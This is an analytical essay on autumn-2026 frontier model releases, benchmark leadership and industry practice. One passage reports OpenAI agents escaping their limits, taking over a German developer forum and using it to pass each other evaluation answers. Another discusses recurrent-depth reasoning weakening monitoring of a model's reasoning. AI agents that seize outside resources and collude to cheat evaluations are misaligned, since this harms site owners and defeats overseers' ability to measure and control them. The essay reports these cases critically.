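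| Terminal-Bench-Science, run by Artificial Analysis | 64.8% | 52.9% | 63.3% | 59.0% | 43.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2, run by ARC Prize | 94.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

Carbon ranked first on the Intelligence Index, just one point ahead of Opus 5.5. Martindale (2026) reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that Carbon was also the least likely to hallucinate. But Opus 5.5 did better on a test of using desktop software (87.2% to 81.5%), and Astra did better on the long engineering tasks of FrontierSWE (65.5% to 61.2%).

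Few customers could use Carbon while it was clearly the leading model. Google opened it to everyone on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), a day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. A week later, Fable 5.2 was leading the index. Google then focused on price again. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) promised frontier-level intelligence for coding and analysis at a lower cost.

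Google announced the pre-training run for Gemini 4 two weeks before the August reorganisation, so the reorganisation does not deserve most of the credit for the model. Zhang, drawing on podcast interviews with Kavukcuoglu, explains that one group at DeepMind prepares the current release while two others work on the next two generations, and that Gemini 4 had been in development for at least a year. The new managers inherited the project, though they may have improved the final training and decided what to release.

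### The predictions that failed

SemiAnalysis had made the boldest prediction, and Carbon's results proved it wrong in less than three months. Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the August article, apologised personally soon after the results came out. On 20 November the firm posted a mock apology form addressed to Hassabis, with tick boxes for excuses such as having only read what people were saying on X. It retracted the word "is" from its headline, changing "Gemini is cooked" (finished) to "Gemini cooked" (did something impressive). Hassabis accepted the apology and said they had forgotten to tick a box for underestimating DeepMind.

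Google had enough talent and computing power to build a frontier model, and Astra didn't frighten it into cancelling Gemini 4. The most pessimistic Reddit users were therefore also wrong, and were right only in that Google never released anything called Gemini 4 Pro. Industry insiders' doubts about whether Google could still catch up, which Shao reported on 3 September, lasted about two months.

SemiAnalysis also thought Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would probably both pass Google in model quality by the end of the year. Meta passed Google on the Intelligence Index in September, but Google was ahead of both again when Carbon reached first place.

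The criticism of Google's condition in the summer holds up better than the forecasts. Arthur Douillard, who works on reinforcement learning for Gemini, wrote in November that the team had printed out the SemiAnalysis article and kept it on their desks as a daily reminder. He thanked the firm for the motivation and admitted some of the problems it described had been real.

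## Was it a watershed week?

Within days of Astra's launch, some commentators had called it a milestone, a new threshold and the start of an era, while others saw an expensive model with uneven results. Often they were judging different things. A week can be a turning point because AI becomes much more capable, a new company takes the lead, companies start releasing dangerous models differently, or the public changes its mind. The evidence from the next three months is strongest for a change in how companies release dangerous models, though that change began in the spring, and weakest for a change of leader.

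Almost all of the argument was about Astra. When Fable 5.1 came out, the newsletter Latent Space described it as "updating the sitting world best model yet again", which praises the model but doesn't suggest a historic event.

### What Greg Burnham said had ended

The most sweeping verdict came from Greg Burnham of Epoch AI: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." OpenAI quotes him in its launch post, under the heading "Advancing scientific discovery", but does not include the question he was asked or the rest of his remarks. The text below the quote is about mathematics, science and health, so he was probably not talking about the AI industry as a whole, let alone Anthropic's and Google's releases that week.

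Burnham's other work suggests he may have meant only that the era in which exam questions could challenge the best models had ended. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, in May he wrote a newsletter called *RIP classic reasoning benchmarks. What's next?* On 1 September he and a colleague, Tom Adamczewski, announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August. Two days later Astra came close to a perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose answers are known.

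He had a good case on that reading. Astra solved only two of the 68 Erdős problems, but mathematicians had left these problems open, and no earlier model had solved any of them.

Mathematicians had started to change how they work before Astra, though, so if an era ended in mathematics, it ended over the summer rather than in one week. Epoch found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April.

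### Was Astra a jump in capability?

OODA Loop's *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential* predicted that GPT-6 would probably "go down as a big milestone" because of computer use. Chatbots, reasoning models and coding agents had each brought a wave of demand for AI, and a model that can operate ordinary programs, such as the 3D design software Blender, could bring a fourth. The columnist was on holiday and relied on hundreds of posts by developers. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026) similarly argued that AI was moving from generating answers to doing research and acting across the digital world.

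In one developer's test, Astra became champion in a Pokémon game in about 18 hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol took almost 97. But Astra was only 2.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, the test of desktop software, so "threshold" is a strong word for its new capabilities.

An early tester writing for Latent Space reported that Astra managed 20 to 50 other agents at once on AI engineering work, starting and stopping test runs, building benchmarks and handling a budget. The tester compared Astra, which cost about $100 for two days, to a junior engineer hired for $200 to $1,000 a day. If that result is typical, it matters more than most benchmark scores, because AI companies use this kind of work to build their next models. However, it is one person's estimate, based on tasks the tester chose.

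Sceptics objected first to the price. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found on launch day that Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol at maximum effort, for the same score on the firm's Intelligence Index. The French technology site LeMagIT, in *GPT-6 Astra : les évaluateurs indépendants tempèrent les affirmations d'OpenAI* (roughly, "independent evaluators temper OpenAI's claims"), wrote that neither Artificial Analysis nor the testing company Vals AI had found a major advance, and that the higher price overshadowed Astra's gains in coding and accuracy.

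That was too harsh. On coding tasks, Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol, cost about the same and scored two points higher. Vals AI found that it scored ten points higher than the next-best model at moving code from one system to another, and worked two to four times faster. The tie with Sol also disappeared within four days, when Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index.

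The complaint that Astra was uneven has held up better. It scored 46.7% on MirrorCode, one of Epoch's coding benchmarks. That put it between Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, and Fable 5, released in June, so the result is no evidence of an advance in September.

The experience of Jozefiak, the Claude enthusiast who resubscribed to Codex, points to rapid progress rather than a single turning point. Jozefiak called Astra "a level above", but it was the third model in twelve months to make such a strong impression, after Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and Fable 5.

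Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, accepted that Astra was a step change on paper but questioned whether that mattered. Romero argued that models had become so strong that "the only benchmark left is reality", and thought Astra wouldn't raise the world's economic output by 5 or 10% in a year, because even a superhuman AI has to wait for people to learn how to use it and reorganise their work around it.

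This is a useful correction to launch-day excitement, and it fits Hong's finding in November that even Astra's successor fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether the week was a turning point. If the effects of every new model take years to appear, an important release and a forgettable one will look the same in everyday life for a long time.

### Astra's score against the earlier trend

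The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better test of whether Astra was a jump. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Models without that kind of reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year. The index has therefore already recorded one watershed, a faster pace of improvement sustained for two years.

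The table shows how much each new record-holder in 2026 added to the previous best, and how much the trend of 14 points a year would have added over the same number of days. The Astra row uses Epoch's launch-day scores, and the last row uses those from its 11 November newsletter.

| New record | Date | ECI | Days since the last record | Gain | Gain predicted by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
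| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.2 | 56 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 28 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 49 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 47 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 169 | 86 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 67 | 5 | 2.6 |

On the launch-day figures, Astra beat the previous best of 163 by six points, almost twice the gain the trend predicted. It was the largest gain by a new record-holder since the full version of o1 in December 2024.

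By 16 September the jump looked ordinary. Lee's breakdown put Astra at 166, four points above Sol. Fable 5 had scored 1.4 points above Sol in Epoch's earlier data, so Astra's gain over Fable 5 was closer to 2.6 points, slightly less than the trend predicted. Epoch's November newsletter again listed Astra at 169.

The index is too imprecise to show which of these answers is right. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166. On the day of the launch, Epoch said that Astra had set a record, but that the score was within the range of uncertainty around the existing trend.

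Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, makes an acceleration more likely. It beat Astra by five points in 67 days, again about twice the trend. From December 2025 to June 2026 the record had risen at about 15 points a year, almost exactly as expected, so two large gains in a row are a noticeable change. They may be the start of a faster trend, but two results are too few to establish one. If the acceleration is real, it began with Astra's launch, and Fable 5.2 contributed nearly as much to it.

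### Who led from September to December

Several analysts thought the week had changed OpenAI's position. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a company trying to "get its groove back" after the Hugging Face breach and a slow run of releases. Between GPT-5.5 in April and Astra in September, OpenAI released one new generation, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Romero went further, suggesting that Astra had seriously damaged the story Anthropic was telling investors before its stock market listing.

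OpenAI had less catching up to do than this implies. Its models held the ECI record from September 2024 until June 2026, except for 16 days when Gemini 2.5 Pro had it and 23 days when Gemini 3 Pro did. Anthropic then took the record by less than a point with Fable 5, having last held it in the summer of 2024. Of the 2026 releases, Fable 5 is the most likely to have changed who was competing for first place.

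Astra did put OpenAI back in front on Epoch's index:

| ECI record-holder | From | Score | How long it led |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 169 (166 in Lee's breakdown) | 67 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 8 days alone |
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Roughly level | |

Sixty-seven days is a normal time for an ECI record to last. Half of those set between September 2024 and June 2026 lasted 55 days or less, and none lasted four months.

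The lead changed more often on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where the original Astra never held first place alone. The dates below assume that each new leader took over on the day its company released or announced it. This assumption is least certain for Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, because its one-point lead over Astra comes from the version of the index that Artificial Analysis introduced five weeks later.

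| First on the Intelligence Index | From | How long it led |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 6 days |
| Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied | 7 September | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 36 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 12 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Still first after GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

Carbon also led by a single point, with 59 to Opus 5.5's 58. With margins that small, it makes more sense to say that three companies had equally good models than that the lead passed from one to another. The week of Astra's launch didn't produce a lasting leader on either index.

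The two companies' strengths have changed much less than their ranks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested the November models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first but was bad at software engineering, while Fable 5.2 was "smart but expensive". Much the same was true of Astra and Fable 5.1 in September. Epoch had already reported part of this pattern in May, finding that Claude models did better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their overall scores suggested.

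The week may have helped OpenAI's sales more than its ranking. By October, OpenAI was winning coding customers from Anthropic, reportedly because its product was cheaper. A company can keep a price advantage even after it loses first place on an index.

### A change in how companies release dangerous models

The newsletter Last Week in AI gave as much attention to the release of Astra as to the model itself. It linked the summer's training pauses to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to pausing development when a model reaches the Critical threshold. Companies had been publishing safety policies for years, but following this one had delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money.

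However, most subscribers waited only a day longer than the defenders, and Anthropic had already been stricter with Mythos Preview in the spring.

The practice has since spread. At the end of September, with Gemini 4 Argon, Google became the third company in six months to give a top model to selected defenders before the public. This is a real change in how the industry works, and the later evidence for it is stronger than for any other claim about a watershed. The practice had started earlier, though, and became normal in September.

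The same week also showed how much companies could still keep to themselves. On 4 September, four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published evidence of another escape by OpenAI's agents. In May and June, the agents had taken over DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German forum for software developers, and used it to pass each other answers to evaluation questions. The site's administrator deleted about 100 pages a day, while the agents created about 400.

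OpenAI at first would not confirm that the agents were its own, but did so the next day. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The company said it needed to disclose more in a "new phase of model capabilities" and promised a framework for reporting incidents. It's hard to give OpenAI much credit for openness, since it confirmed this only after outsiders found the evidence on a public website.

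### The possible watershed in how models reason

Some safety researchers thought the week might be a turning point for a more worrying reason. The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model go over a problem repeatedly inside its network without writing anything down. That would leave less text for safety monitoring to check.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, was "extremely concerned" by the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, called the technique "playing with fire". Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, feared a gradual move to models that do nearly all their reasoning in latent space, the internal numbers that people can't read. OpenAI replied that Astra's written reasoning was still legible and denied moving in that direction.

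The most striking evidence comes from the British government's AI institute. According to the launch-day summary in Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's biggest LLM launch of all time*, the institute estimated how long a task Astra could handle without writing out any reasoning, measured by the time the task takes a person. Its estimate was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol. This more than eightfold increase in one generation is a far sharper break than anything in the ECI scores.

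One measurement isn't enough to establish a trend, and Astra still appeared to need written reasoning for the hardest problems. But Last Week in AI cited reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing similar techniques. If they adopt them, people may remember September 2026 less for Astra's scores than for when reading a model's reasoning began to fail as a safety check. Tests of later models would show whether this is happening.

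### Did the public mood change?

Latent Space counted 36 million views and 164,000 likes for Astra's launch in about nine hours, while Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.1 had drawn well over 12 million views. The newsletter said Anthropic's launches had usually been far more popular than OpenAI's, and that this was the first time the order had reversed.

Some people who were paying attention weren't excited. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) found the announcement "a bit anticlimactic" because most people couldn't use Astra yet, and he was content to keep using the older model. Willison called Astra OpenAI's competitor to Fable and pointed out that it "doesn't win at everything".

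Views and likes mostly measure the interest of people who already follow AI companies online. They don't distinguish delight from alarm, and many of the responses to this launch were complaints about having no access. OpenAI's decision on 11 September to stop selling new $200 subscriptions is better evidence, because it shows that people wanted to pay for Astra. But most of them were probably heavy users of AI already.

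None of these writers cited surveys with the same questions from before and after the launch, which they would need to show that the wider public had changed its mind.
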